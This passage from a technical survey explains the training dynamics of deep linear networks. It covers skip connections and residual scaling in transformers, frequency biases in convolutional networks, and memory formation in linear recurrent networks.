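The average does not show how evenly a network scales different directions. For wide, deep networks with β = 1/√L, the squared singular values of the end-to-end matrix range from about 0.05 to 21. In a plain Gaussian network of 100 layers, the largest is 273. With β = 1/L and 100 layers, the range is only 0.75 to 1.3, so skip connections can bring a network close to isometry without orthogonal weights.

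The growth formula also holds for branches of the form W ReLU(h) if the entries of W have variance 2/N, which compensates for the units that ReLU sets to zero.

### Layers close to the identity

Since h + Wh = (I + W)h, a skip connection around a single linear layer gives the same network as a plain layer that starts near the identity. Hardt and Ma (2016), in *Identity Matters in Deep Learning*, analysed the network

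f(x) = (I + A_L) ... (I + A_1) x,

trained to reproduce a linear map R from noisy examples.

Deep networks of this kind need only small weights. To double its input, a network of 100 layers can multiply it by 2^0.01 in each layer, so every A_j is 0.007 times the identity. To rotate its input by 180 degrees, it can rotate by 1.8 degrees in each layer, and the singular values of every A_j are then about 0.03. Hardt and Ma proved that if R has a positive determinant and the network is deep enough, there is a global minimum in which no singular value of any A_j exceeds

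(4π + 3γ)/L,

where γ is the largest absolute value of ln σ over the singular values σ of R.

The condition on the determinant excludes the case that Shamir found hard, in which a network with one unit per layer has to learn the factor -1. Hardt and Ma avoid this difficulty by adding one input and requiring the network to output the negative of that input. The network can then reverse both signs with a gradual rotation.

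They also proved that there are no saddle points near the identity. The gradient for each layer is the error matrix multiplied by the inputs' correlation matrix and by all the other layers. If every A_j has singular values below 1, none of these layers can erase a direction, so the gradient is zero only where the error is zero. The squared gradient is at least the excess loss multiplied by

4L (1 - τ)^(2L-2) σ_min,

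where τ bounds the singular values of every A_j and σ_min is the smallest variance of the inputs in any direction. For L = 100, the factor (1 - τ)^(2L-2) is 0.14 if τ = 0.01 but about 10^(-9) if τ = 0.1, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the layers move away from the identity. The theorem also does not ensure that training stays in this region. *Gradient descent with identity initialization efficiently learns positive definite linear transformations* (2018) closes this gap for the targets named in its title.

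Hardt and Ma then trained convolutional ReLU networks with skip connections but no BatchNorm, starting from much smaller weights than usual. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 6.38%, compared with 6.43% for the best of the original residual networks. On ImageNet, the error was 35.29%, compared with 25.03% for the 34-layer network they had adapted. They attribute the ImageNet gap to underfitting. These results support using small starting weights but do not test the theorem, because each branch had two convolutions with a ReLU between them, while the theorem covers branches with one matrix.

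### Why shortcuts skip two layers

The 2015 paper that introduced residual networks reported no benefit from skipping a single layer. *Demystifying ResNet* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2016) explained this by comparing the curvature of the loss for skips of different lengths when all the branch weights are zero. The table shows the result for a single mode of strength s = 1.5 and R branches.

| Weights per branch | Network | Eigenvalues of the Hessian at zero |
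|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 + a_1) ... (1 + a_R) x | 0.5 and 0.5(R + 1) |
| 2 | (1 + a_1 b_1) ... (1 + a_R b_R) x | 0.5 and -0.5 |
| 3 | (1 + a_1 b_1 c_1) ... (1 + a_R b_R c_R) x | all 0 |

The condition number of the Hessian is the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue in absolute value. It is R + 1 with one weight per branch, so it grows with depth, but it is 1 at any depth with two weights per branch. Near zero, a_1 affects the output only if b_1 changes too, so each branch contributes the same two eigenvalues. With several modes, the condition number depends on the data but still not on depth. With three weights per branch, zero is a flat saddle, as in the plain three-weight network.

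Li and colleagues proved that this pattern also holds with activation functions, provided that all of them are smooth at zero and those inside and after the branch map zero to zero. The activations' slopes at zero scale every eigenvalue by the same factor, so the condition number does not change. The proof covers tanh, but for ReLU it relies on a smooth approximation.

A large condition number does not always slow training. In the one-weight case, all the weights start at zero and change equally, so gradient descent moves only along the direction with the largest eigenvalue, never along the others. The two-weight network starts at a saddle point and needs small random weights to leave it, which it does at a rate proportional to |s - 1|, regardless of depth. The curvature at zero therefore only partly explains training speed.

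Li and colleagues' experiments gave clearer evidence for skip connections of length two. They trained linear networks for 1,000 epochs on whitened MNIST images, reduced to ten input components, and tuned the learning rate for each network. Networks that skipped two layers stayed near the best possible loss as depth increased. Plain networks initialized with scaled random weights did not, and at a depth of 96 the learning rate made almost no difference to their final loss. Networks with skip connections still trained well with ReLU inside the branches, while plain ReLU networks of depth 64 stalled with both random and orthogonal initial weights.

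Li and colleagues also varied the length of the shortcuts in a residual network for CIFAR-10, keeping the number of weights fixed and averaging over ten runs. Beyond 400 layers, only networks with shortcuts of length two improved with depth. They conclude that the favourable landscape Hardt and Ma found for shortcuts of length one does not carry over to nonlinear networks.

### From skip connections to separate paths

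Multiplying out (1 + a_1 b_1)(1 + a_2 b_2) gives 1 + a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + a_1 b_1 a_2 b_2, so the network is a sum of four paths of different lengths. A network with R branches has 2^R paths, which share weights.

Skip connections complicate the training equations. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, collect all the weights of a plain network in one large matrix A, so that its power A^L contains the input-output map. This no longer works with a skip connection, because the path through it has fewer layers. They make the path lengths equal by adding artificial units along the shortcut with weights fixed at 1, but the gradient flow must then exclude those weights from training. A skip connection also breaks part of the conservation law. In the scalar network c(1 + ab)dx, where the 1 is the skip connection, a² - b² and c² - d² stay constant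 during training, but a² - c² does not, because doubling c and halving a changes the output.

The equations are simpler when the parallel paths have separate weights and only their outputs are added. Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022), in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, asked how such paths divide the modes of a task between them. Suppose two paths with D balanced weight matrices each have learned strengths K_1 and K_2 of one mode. Both grow until K_1 + K_2 = s, and under gradient flow

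dK_1/dK_2 = (K_1/K_2)^(2-2/D).

For D = 2 the exponent is 1, so the paths keep their starting proportions. For larger D the exponent is above 1, and the leading path increases its lead until the two together have learned the mode, which removes the error driving both. The table shows the final shares for s = 1 when one path starts at 0.0011 and the other at 0.0010.

| Weight matrices per path | Share of the leading path | Share of the other path |
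|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 48% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |
| 7 | 96% | 4% |

With random initial weights, one path gets ahead by chance. Shi and colleagues show that infinitely wide paths start out identical and share every mode equally, whereas finite paths differ slightly and depth amplifies the difference. In their simulations of two paths with 1,000 units per layer, the paths shared the modes roughly equally when each had two weight matrices. With seven, each of the strongest modes was concentrated in one path, and which path it was depended on the random initial weights. Networks with ReLU and tanh showed the same trend.

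An early disadvantage can have the same effect. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), when one path was blocked for the first 150 epochs, the other learned all the features. The effect was similar with tanh and ReLU. According to *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025), one path takes over if it finishes learning before the other begins.

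These results assume small steps, and Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, found that large steps can reverse them. Compared with using one path, sharing a mode equally among H paths of L layers multiplies the curvature of the loss at the solution by H^(2/L-1). For two paths of 20 layers and s = 1, the curvature falls from 20 to 10.7. The largest stable learning rate is 2 divided by the curvature, which is 0.1 for the one-path solution and 0.19 for the shared one.

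In their simulations with learning rates between these limits, one path first took over the mode, as it does under gradient flow. The output then began to oscillate around the target, which moved strength to the other path until the curvature was low enough for training to settle. Large steps also spread a mode over paths of unequal depth, although gradient flow favours the shallower one. Much larger steps can change the sign of the leading path and prevent the rebalancing.

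In a tanh network with two three-layer paths, Kim and Lee saw both one path dominate and the two paths share the modes. Full sharing required slightly higher learning rates than in a linear network. In practice, therefore, whether one path dominates depends on the learning rate as well as the depth.

### Residual scaling in transformers

A transformer's layers have the form h + L^(-α)F(h), where F is an attention block or a small fully connected network. The growth calculation requires α to be at least 1/2, but experiments on language models favour α = 1.

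Dey, Zhang and colleagues (*Don't be lazy*, 2025) trained transformers with 2 to 128 layers and a normalisation layer at the start of each branch. With α = 1 and matching adjustments to the other training settings, the best learning rate and initial weight size were the same at every depth. With α = 1/2 or no depth scaling, they changed with depth. In models with 1.9 billion weights, α = 1 needed less computation than µP without depth scaling to reach the same loss: 11.8% less when each method used its best shape, and 34.4% less at 179 layers.

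A linear branch with two matrices, βVUh, explains the difference. If training changes the matrices by δV and δU, the output of the branch changes by

β(δV U + V δU + δV δU)h.

Random starting branches partly cancel, but learned changes can point the same way in every layer, so they add up. Suppose V and U have size 1, each changes by an amount δ, and L = 100. With β = 1/√L = 0.1, the terms where only V or only U changes add up to roughly 100 × 0.1 × δ, so δ has to be about 0.1 to keep the total change near 1. The terms where both change then add up to only 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1, and this sum shrinks toward zero as the network gets deeper. Each branch therefore behaves like its first-order expansion, which is lazy learning. With β = 1/L, δ can be about 1, and both kinds of term contribute.

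A branch with only one matrix has no term that multiplies changes to two matrices. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) therefore predicts that the right scaling depends on the number of matrices in the branch. In its tests on transformers similar to GPT-2, whose branches have several matrices, the rule for two or more matrices kept the best learning rate stable as depth increased, but the rule for one matrix did not.

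Other results are mixed. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that α = 1 worked for every optimiser it tested, on models with 3 to 192 layers. *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2023) reported good transfer with α = 1/2, including in vision transformers trained with Adam. In *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025), the best learning rate stayed near 0.25 whichever residual scaling the model used, so the choice of scaling may matter less with some optimisers.

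The formula for signal growth has the same form in ReLU networks without normalisation. The Hessian result for shortcuts of length two also keeps its form with smooth activations, but only at the starting point. In deep ReLU networks, shortcuts of length two still have an advantage, but only its direction carries over from the linear case. The theorem about layers near the identity is not a good guide to nonlinear networks, where shortcuts of length one have not helped. Competition between paths has the same direction in tanh and ReLU networks trained with small steps as in linear networks, but large steps can reverse it even in linear networks. For transformers, the linear analysis of signal growth at the start of training gives only a lower limit on α. An analysis that includes the learned changes in a two-matrix linear branch correctly predicts α = 1 for most of the language models tested,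 though not for every optimiser.

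## Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer restricts the connections between one layer and the next by applying the same weights at every position of the input. In linear networks, this restriction changes the solution that training reaches and, if the filters are small, the functions that the network can represent.

### Weight sharing and frequencies

Suppose the input is a row of D numbers, such as one line of pixels. A convolutional layer with weights w_0 to w_(D-1), together called a filter, computes

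h_d = Σ_j w_j x_(d+j).

In a circular convolution, positions past the end of the input wrap around to its start. Each row of the layer's weight matrix is therefore the row above it shifted by one place, so the matrix has D independent weights, compared with D² in a fully connected layer. Practical networks use filters much shorter than the input, which is equivalent to fixing most of the w_j at zero.

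The Fourier transform writes a row of D numbers as a sum of D waves of different frequencies, and its coefficients give the size and phase of each wave. Convolution has a simple effect on a single wave. If x_d = e^(2πikd/D), where k is the frequency, then

h_d = (Σ_j w_j e^(2πikj/D)) e^(2πikd/D).

When the input to a circular convolution is a wave, the output is the same wave multiplied by a number that depends on the filter and the frequency but not on the position. A second convolutional layer multiplies the wave by another such number. A stack of full-width circular convolutions therefore scales each frequency separately, so it behaves like many copies of the network abx, one for each frequency.

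### Depth and the number of frequencies

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, used this fact to compare two linear binary classifiers. Each has L layers and a single output, whose sign determines the predicted class. One is fully connected, and the other has L - 1 full-width convolutional layers followed by a fully connected output layer. Both can represent every linear function β·x, so any difference between their solutions must come from training.

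They assumed linearly separable data and an exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy when the loss is small. They also assumed that training drives the loss to zero and that the weights and gradients settle into fixed directions. As with cross-entropy, gradient descent then favours a small sum of squared weights among the solutions that classify every example with a margin of at least 1. The next step is to find the smallest such sum for a given β.

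If L numbers have a product of size b, the sum of their squares is smallest when they all have size b^(1/L), and it then equals L b^(2/L). In the fully connected network, b is the Euclidean length of β, so the smallest sum of squared weights that produces β is L|β|^(2/L). This rises with |β| at every depth, so the shortest β that achieves the margin minimizes it. That β is the maximum-margin classifier, which fully connected networks reach at any depth.

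In the convolutional network, each frequency needs its own L numbers, and the costs add up to

L Σ_k |b_k|^(2/L),

where b_k is the Fourier coefficient of β at frequency k, scaled so that the squares of the coefficients sum to |β|². Consider two weight vectors for an input of four numbers. The vector (1, 0, 0, 0) has four Fourier coefficients of size ½, and (½, ½, ½, ½) has a single coefficient of size 1. Both have length 1, so a fully connected network rates them equal. The table gives their cost in a convolutional network, without the common factor L.

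| Layers L | Four frequencies of size ½ | One frequency of size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.48 | 1 |
| Infinitely many | 4 | 1 |

As L grows, the penalty approaches a count of the frequencies in use. (Because the weights are real numbers, frequencies k and D - k have coefficients of equal size, so most single cosines count as two.)

The difference appears even with one training example. Let the input be (3, 1, 1, 1), with a positive label. Its Fourier coefficients are also 3, 1, 1 and 1. The fully connected network ends with weights proportional to (3, 1, 1, 1). The two-layer convolutional network keeps only the strongest frequency, the constant one, and so gives all four inputs equal weight.

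For two layers, Gunasekar and colleagues proved that training reaches the classifier with the lowest penalty. For more layers the penalty is not convex, and they proved only the weaker result that training ends at a stationary point. In the one-example problem with L = 4, a filter that uses all four frequencies, with the least weight on the strongest, is also a stationary point, although its penalty is about three times the minimum.

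The mechanism resembles the low-rank bias, with frequencies in place of singular values, but it works even with a single output, because a convolutional network still has many frequencies in that case.

The outcome also depends on the starting weights and the optimiser. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) started fully connected and convolutional linear networks at the same linear function, and they followed different paths during training. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) trained a two-layer linear convolutional network with sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each gradient at nearby weights with a higher loss. The size of the starting weights affected which frequency band dominated the final network.

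### What small filters can represent

The penalty formula applies only to filters as wide as the input. Gunasekar and colleagues left the case of shorter filters open, and *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) notes that closed-form solutions remain hard to find even for two layers. Researchers know more about which functions small filters can represent.

Two filters of width 2, (a, b) and (c, d), combine into one filter of width 3:

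(A, B, C) = (ac, ad + bc, bd).

Stacking the filters (a, b) and (c, d) gives the filter (ac, ad + bc, bd), whose entries are the coefficients of the polynomial (ax + b)(cx + d). Kohn, Merkh and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks*, use this link to describe which filters a stack can compute. The quadratic Ax² + Bx + C splits into two real factors only if B² is at least 4AC, so two stacked filters of width two can produce (1, 2, 1) but not (1, 0, 1). For one-dimensional filters that move one position at a time, with one filter per layer, Kohn and colleagues proved that a stack can represent every filter of the combined width if and only if at most one of its filters has an even width.

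| Widths of the stacked filters | Filters of width 5 that the stack can represent |
|---|---|
| 3, 3 | All |
| 4, 2 | Those whose polynomial has at least two real roots |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | Those whose polynomial has only real roots |

A narrow layer in a fully connected network limits the rank of the product through equations, whereas the limits here are inequalities.

The inequalities can trap training in a bad local minimum. Suppose a network with two filters of width 2 has to learn x_1 + 0.9x_3 from uncorrelated inputs of variance 1. It cannot produce the combined filter (1, 0, 0.9), and the best it can do is (1, 0, 0), with an average squared error of 0.81. But (0, 0, 0.9), with an error of 1, is a local minimum. Raising the first entry, A, from zero to a small ε reduces the error by about 2ε, but it also requires the square of the middle entry, B², to be at least 3.6ε, which adds at least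 that much to the error. Kohn and colleagues showed that linear convolutional networks can have bad local minima, unlike the fully connected ones discussed earlier, which settled a question that had been open since 1989.

In this example, the two filters at each minimum are multiples of each other. Kohn and colleagues found that this is typical. For one-dimensional filters that move one position at a time, every point of zero gradient either is a global minimum or corresponds to a polynomial with a repeated root, so they expect that trained networks will often contain repeated filters.

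The rule does not cover images or filters that skip positions, so the odd filter widths in most image models do not remove the problem. Two 3-by-3 filters have 18 weights and combine into a 5-by-5 filter with 25 entries, so they cannot represent every such filter. When the first of two width-2 filters moves two positions at a time, the combined polynomial is (ax + b)(cx² + d), and its coefficients A, B, C and D, in order, must satisfy AD = BC. *The Riemannian Geometry Associated to Gradient Flows of Linear Convolutional Networks* (2025) treats such cases as products of polynomials with missing powers. Practical networks have many filters per layer, which loosens these limits. For example, the filter (1, 0, 1) is the sum of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so two parallel pairs of filters can represent it.

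### Dominant frequencies during training

Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023), in *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset*, studied which frequencies a linear convolutional network learns, and when. Their network has one filter as large as the image, followed by a fully connected layer with one output per class, and it trains on squared error from small weights. They solved its training dynamics exactly for images that each consist of a single cosine pattern, with a different frequency for each class. The modes follow the same S-shaped curves as in a fully connected network, with the strongest learned first. The convolution changes only the speed of learning, which for images of n by n pixels is multiplied by n for every mode, and by a further 0.71 for every mode except a uniform image.

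When a mode contains several frequencies, those frequencies compete. Let φ_k be the size of frequency k in the mode, w_k the filter's coefficient at that frequency, s the strength of the mode and a the strength learned so far. Then, approximately,

d|w_k|²/dt is proportional to |w_k|² φ_k (s - a).

The factor (s - a) is the same for every frequency, so the frequencies grow at rates proportional to φ_k until the mode is complete. If two frequencies have φ_k in the ratio 4 to 3, the squared coefficient of the first grows 10,000-fold in the time that of the second grows 1,000-fold. Smaller starting weights leave more time for this gap to widen. The final filter contains mainly the dominant frequencies of each mode, an effect that Pinson and colleagues call the dominant frequency bias.

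The bias need not favour low frequencies, although many researchers have found that neural networks learn low frequencies first. The two accounts often predict the same order of learning, because strong modes usually describe broad differences in shape, which correspond to low frequencies. Pinson and colleagues left the exact relationship between the two accounts open.

Tests of the theory used pictures of a circle, an octagon, a square and a star, and four classes of CIFAR-10 photographs. The convolutional network's filter was a sparse mixture of the dominant frequencies of the modes learned so far. A frequency that grew while the network learned one mode started out larger when it learned the next. On the photographs, the fully connected network learned all its modes within about 18,000 samples and then began to overfit. The convolutional network needed many more samples but did not overfit,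 possibly because it used fewer frequencies.

Pinson and colleagues also trained two deeper networks on all of CIFAR-10, each with four convolutional layers of 16 channels (parallel sets of filtered outputs) and 8 by 8 pixel filters. One was linear, and the other had ReLU activations and max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small region. Both learned the modes in stages and in the same order, but the ReLU network learned them later. The ReLU network reached a lower final loss even though its modes reached the same final strengths as the linear network's, so it must also have learned something that the modes do not capture. The comparison tracked the modes but not the frequencies in the filters, so it is stronger evidence for the order of learning than for the dominant frequency bias.

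### Ten thousand layers

Frequencies also determine how far a signal travels through an untrained network. In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) studied tanh networks with many channels and random filters. They tracked how correlations between image positions change from layer to layer. Near the state that these correlations approach, small deviations follow approximately linear equations, with a separate equation for each frequency.

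Suppose a one-dimensional filter of width 3 has random weights of equal variance. At the best choice of variance, each layer multiplies a deviation of frequency k by

(1 + 2 cos(2πk/D)) / 3.

A uniform pattern keeps its full size, while one that repeats every eight positions keeps about 80% per layer and 1.3% after 20 layers. A deep stack of such filters therefore removes most of the image's spatial structure before training begins.

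To prevent this, Xiao and colleagues set all the weights in each filter to zero except those at the centre, which makes the factor 1 for every frequency. They made the central weights a random orthogonal matrix that mixes the channels, and kept the signals small enough for tanh to be nearly linear. This gives the network dynamical isometry. They call the scheme Delta-Orthogonal initialisation and used it to train networks of up to 10,000 layers without skip connections or normalisation layers.

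| Starting weights | Layers | Dataset | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-Orthogonal | 10,000 | MNIST | 99% |
| Delta-Orthogonal | 10,000 | CIFAR-10 | 82% |
| Orthogonal, spread over the filter | 2,048 | CIFAR-10 | About 70% |
| Gaussian, spread over the filter | 259 | CIFAR-10 | Below 70% |

The number of epochs needed for training did not depend on depth between 1,250 and 10,000 layers. Orthogonal initial weights spread over the filter let very deep networks fit the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, but test accuracy fell with depth, and the deepest network did little better than a fully connected one. In a separate test of five Gaussian initialization schemes, accuracy fell faster with depth when the initial weights suppressed more frequencies. This is good evidence that the suppressed frequencies carried useful information.

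The experiment showed that depth alone need not prevent training, even with 10,000 layers, but Xiao and colleagues report that test accuracy stopped improving after tens or hundreds of layers. A 50-layer network that did not shrink the image early on reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the best earlier tanh result they could find. The residual networks that Hardt and Ma trained without BatchNorm did better. Xiao and colleagues conclude that skip connections and normalisation probably lead to better models, as well as making training easier.

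### Frequencies in trained image models

Recent tests suggest that trained image models often rely on few frequencies, but that convolution is not the only cause. For each ImageNet class, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for a small set of frequencies that is enough for a model to recognise the class. They removed all but about 5% of the frequencies from the images and found that the models still recognised many classes. The most extreme case was "window screen", where ResNet18, a convolutional network, recognised 66% of the original images and 94% of the filtered ones.

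Vision transformers, which have no stacked convolutions, behaved similarly, so the explanation may lie partly in the images, or in gradient descent more generally. The frequencies that Wang and colleagues found are enough for recognition, but models may still use the others, and some recognised such classes better from the full image. Models recognised classes with these shortcuts better than other classes in ordinary photographs, but worse in drawings, paintings and other renditions, which lack the usual textures.

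Pinson and colleagues had suggested that the dominant frequency bias could explain why convolutional networks rely on texture instead of shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, question whether they do. Earlier tests used images whose shape and texture pointed to different classes. Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed shape, texture and colour one at a time, and found that convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape. Models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, so this reliance depends on the kind of image as well as the architecture. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that models rely on low frequencies in tasks that depend on texture, and finds that on CIFAR-10 both the lower and the higher frequencies within the bottom half of the spectrum contribute.

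An image can be described by the amplitudes of its spatial frequencies and by their phases, which determine where edges appear. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, trained a small nonlinear network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace, then swapped the phases between the two classes in the test images. Early in training the swap did not affect performance, so the network was using only the amplitudes. Later the swap lowered performance, because the network had begun to use the phases as well.

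A linear network would fail at this task if the patches came from random positions in the fabric. The average patch of each class would then be almost uniform, and a linear network can separate the classes only by their average patches. It could not use even the sizes of the frequencies.

Strong frequencies nevertheless help nonlinear networks learn from phases. In natural images, low frequencies are much stronger than high ones. When Ricci and colleagues made all frequencies equally strong in images from ImageNet and CIFAR-100, ResNet18 started learning later. Giving every image the same average spectrum sped up learning, although a shared spectrum does not help tell classes apart. This fits the linear account, in which networks learn strong directions in the data first, but here the network uses those directions to learn something that no linear network can represent.

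ReLU convolutional networks learn modes in the same general order as linear ones, but with a delay. With random filters, tanh networks lose spatial frequencies in the same way as linear networks when the starting variance is near its best value. None of these experiments tests the penalty Σ|b_k|^(2/L) in a nonlinear network. Trained convolutional models rely on few frequencies, which at most agrees with the direction of the penalty's effect. Transformers do the same, so this reliance is not specific to convolution. The limits on small filters apply to linear networks with one filter per layer and are a poor guide to what ordinary convolutional networks can represent.

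## Recurrent networks

Recurrent networks share weights across time steps, much as convolutional networks share them across positions, so they can process sequences of any length, such as sentences or recordings. The linear version keeps a hidden state h and updates it with each input x:

h(t+1) = W_h h(t) + W_x x(t).

After the last input, at t = T, a third matrix W_y turns the hidden state into the output.

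### One matrix, many layers

If the hidden state starts at zero, substituting each step into the next gives the output

W_y W_x x(T) + W_y W_h W_x x(T-1) + ... + W_y W_h^(T-1) W_x x(1).

A linear recurrent network is a sum of deep linear networks, one for each input, that share their weights. With T inputs, the last input passes through two matrices and the first through T + 1, so with ten inputs the depths range from two to eleven.

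Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, studied the effect of weight sharing by comparing very wide networks with shared and separate weights, each with one input at the start and one target at the end. For linear networks, both kinds represent the data in the same way after training if the target is small relative to the output that random weights would produce. Above a critical target size, the hidden states at different time steps align with one another in the recurrent network but not in the network with separate weights. One eigenvalue of W_h, the factor by which W_h stretches a direction that it does not turn, also moves away from the others.

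### Late and strong correlations come first

Proca, Dominé and colleagues (2025), in *Learning dynamics in linear recurrent neural networks*, extended the theory of modes to sequences. They assume whitened inputs that are also uncorrelated across time. Each mode keeps the same input and output directions throughout the sequence, so only its strength s_i varies with the time step i. If the starting weights line up with the modes, each mode has one input weight a, one recurrent weight b and one output weight c. Input i is multiplied once by a, T - i times by b and once by c, so apart from a constant the loss for the mode is

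½ Σ_i (s_i - c b^(T-i) a)².

They call this the energy of the network, and training is gradient flow on it. A feedforward mode has one strength to fit, while a recurrent mode has T strengths to fit with only three weights.

Suppose b = 0.5 and T = 10. Apart from the factor ac, the last input then has a weight of 1 and the first has a weight of 0.5⁹, or about 0.002. The same weights scale each input's contribution to the gradient. If a and c start small and equal, and b stays at 0.5, their product first grows at the rate 2 Σ_i b^(T-i) s_i. For a correlation of strength 1, this rate is 2 if the target correlates only with the last input, and about 0.004, or 512 times slower, if it correlates only with the first. The speed of learning therefore depends on when a correlation occurs as well as on its strength, whereas in a feedforward network only the strength matters.

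A simulation by Proca and colleagues shows that timing can matter more than total strength. They compared two tasks with seven inputs each. In the first, the strength doubled at each step and reached 1.1 at the last input. In the second, it fell from 0.89 to 0.5. The network learned the first task faster, although its strengths add up to 2.2, compared with 4.7 for the second.

### Tasks that force an unstable solution

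Three weights can fit all T strengths only if the strengths form a geometric sequence, s_i = s_T q^(T-i). The weights then satisfy b = q and ac = s_T. If earlier inputs matter more than later ones, b = q is above 1, and the hidden state grows at every step. With q = 1.1 and 100 inputs, repeated multiplication by b scales the first input by about 12,500.

Proca and colleagues tested this on tasks whose strengths do not form a geometric sequence, without whitened inputs or aligned weights. In one task, the target was the sum of six inputs, each divided by its time step, so early inputs mattered most. Some singular values of the trained network reached the solution while others kept fluctuating. When later inputs mattered more, training converged smoothly. They report that for long sequences, exploding gradients make training impossible on tasks where early inputs matter most.

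A network can also fit its training sequences perfectly and fail on longer ones. Adding up the inputs requires b = 1 and ac = 1 for any sequence length. Averaging four inputs requires b = 1 and ac = ¼, which gives 25 times the average on 100 inputs. Proca and colleagues trained networks on four noisy inputs, starting from small random weights, and the networks learned these solutions. Only the networks trained to add extrapolated perfectly to 100 inputs.

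If no geometric sequence fits, the recurrent weight b may stay at zero. For example, when the target depends only on the first and last inputs, any b above zero makes the network also respond to the inputs in between, which adds to the loss. For sequences of more than three inputs, the best b stays at zero until the first input's correlation with the target is about as strong as the last one's, and then it jumps. Every mode with b = 0 lowers the rank of W_h, so a recurrent network can end with low rank because some modes do not need memory.

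### Recurrence and feature learning

Raising b from 0.5 to 1 in the ten-step example multiplies the first input's weight by 512 and leaves the last input's unchanged. Training b therefore changes which inputs the network responds to, so one might expect recurrence to favour rich learning.

Proca and colleagues measured how much the neural tangent kernel turned during training, using one minus the cosine similarity between its starting and final values. In networks with four hidden units, the kernel turned further for longer sequences, and it turned substantially even when the starting weights were fairly large. With 300 hidden units, it turned mainly when the starting weights were small, so width still makes learning lazier.

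They caution that any weight change alters the kernel more when the sequence is longer. The experiment is therefore better evidence that recurrent networks learn features than that learning becomes steadily richer as sequences get longer.

### Learning to integrate

Remembering an input for a long time requires an eigenvalue close to the edge of stability. In *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025) worked out how gradient flow creates one. Their network runs in continuous time, and its hidden state decays unless W_h sustains it. A direction with eigenvalue w decays at the rate r = 1 - w. The input is random noise, and the target is a running sum in which an input from time t ago has weight e^(-r* t), so a smaller target rate r* means a longer memory.

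The eigenvalues of a large random W_h fill a disc around zero, whose radius σ is set by the size of the starting weights. If σ is small, training has two phases. The read-in weights, which receive the input, and the read-out weights, which produce the output, first turn towards the average of their starting directions. Together they add a component of rank one to W_h. This phase takes a time proportional to ln(1/σ), and at its end one eigenvalue leaves the disc. From then on the network weights an input from time t ago by ac e^(-rt), where a and c are the strengths of the read-in and read-out weights. The loss becomes

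(ac)²/(2r) - 2ac/(r + r*) + 1/(2r*).

The second phase adjusts a, c and r, and it can end abruptly because r appears in the denominators. In the simplest case, ac stays at 1 and r* is zero, which means perfect memory. Gradient flow then gives dr/ds = -3/(2r²), where s is training time, so r³ falls at a constant rate. If r starts at 1, it reaches zero at s = 2/9. The memory lasts about 1/r, which doubles only after 87.5% of the training time and reaches ten times its initial value after 99.9%. Learning therefore speeds up toward the end, whereas in a feedforward network it slows down as a mode nears its final strength.

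A network can learn the task lazily only if the eigenvalue it needs already lies inside the disc, that is, if r* is between 1 - σ and 1 + σ. With σ = 0.5, the smallest rate it can learn lazily is 0.5, which corresponds to a memory of two time units. Bordelon and colleagues proved this for infinitely wide networks. In simulated networks with 250 units, the recurrent weights changed more as the target moved out of the disc.

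More complicated targets are harder to analyse. To produce a damped oscillation, the network needs a pair of complex eigenvalues. When training started from very small weights, two eigenvalues left the disc one after the other, collided and became such a pair. When the target had three decay rates, the eigenvalues collided and separated repeatedly. Bordelon and colleagues could predict the pair's path only after it had left the disc, and they left the three-rate case to future work.

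### Noise in the hidden state

The activity of biological neurons fluctuates even when their input is constant, so neuroscientists need to know whether this account still holds with noise. In *A Theory of Noisy Linear Recurrent Neural Network Learning Dynamics*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) added random noise to the hidden state in nearly the same task.

Without noise, a² - c² stays constant during training, as in the two-weight feedforward network. Noise makes this difference change because it enters after the read-in weights and before the read-out weights. If a rises from 1 to 10 and c falls from 1 to 0.1, the signal is unchanged but the variance of the noise in the output falls 100-fold. Without a weight penalty, training therefore keeps raising a and lowering c.

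A weight penalty discourages large read-in weights, and above a critical noise level the best network outputs zero. For r* = 1 and a penalty of strength 0.2, Vastola and Rajan's formula gives a critical variance of 2.15 per unit of time. Halving the penalty raises it to 4.8. If a and c are fixed at 1, the decay rate changes instead. At a variance of 1, the best rate is 2.4 times the target, so the network forgets too quickly, and at variances of 3 or more the rate grows without limit.

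Noise also affects the direction in which the weights align. With r* = 1 and a hidden state that decays at rate 1 on its own, the weights grow at a rate of 0.5 along a noise-free direction and 0.31 along a direction with noise variance 1. In the time the weights grow 1,000-fold along the noise-free direction, they grow only about 70-fold along the noisy one. The solution therefore depends less on the random starting weights than it would without noise.

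### Local learning rules

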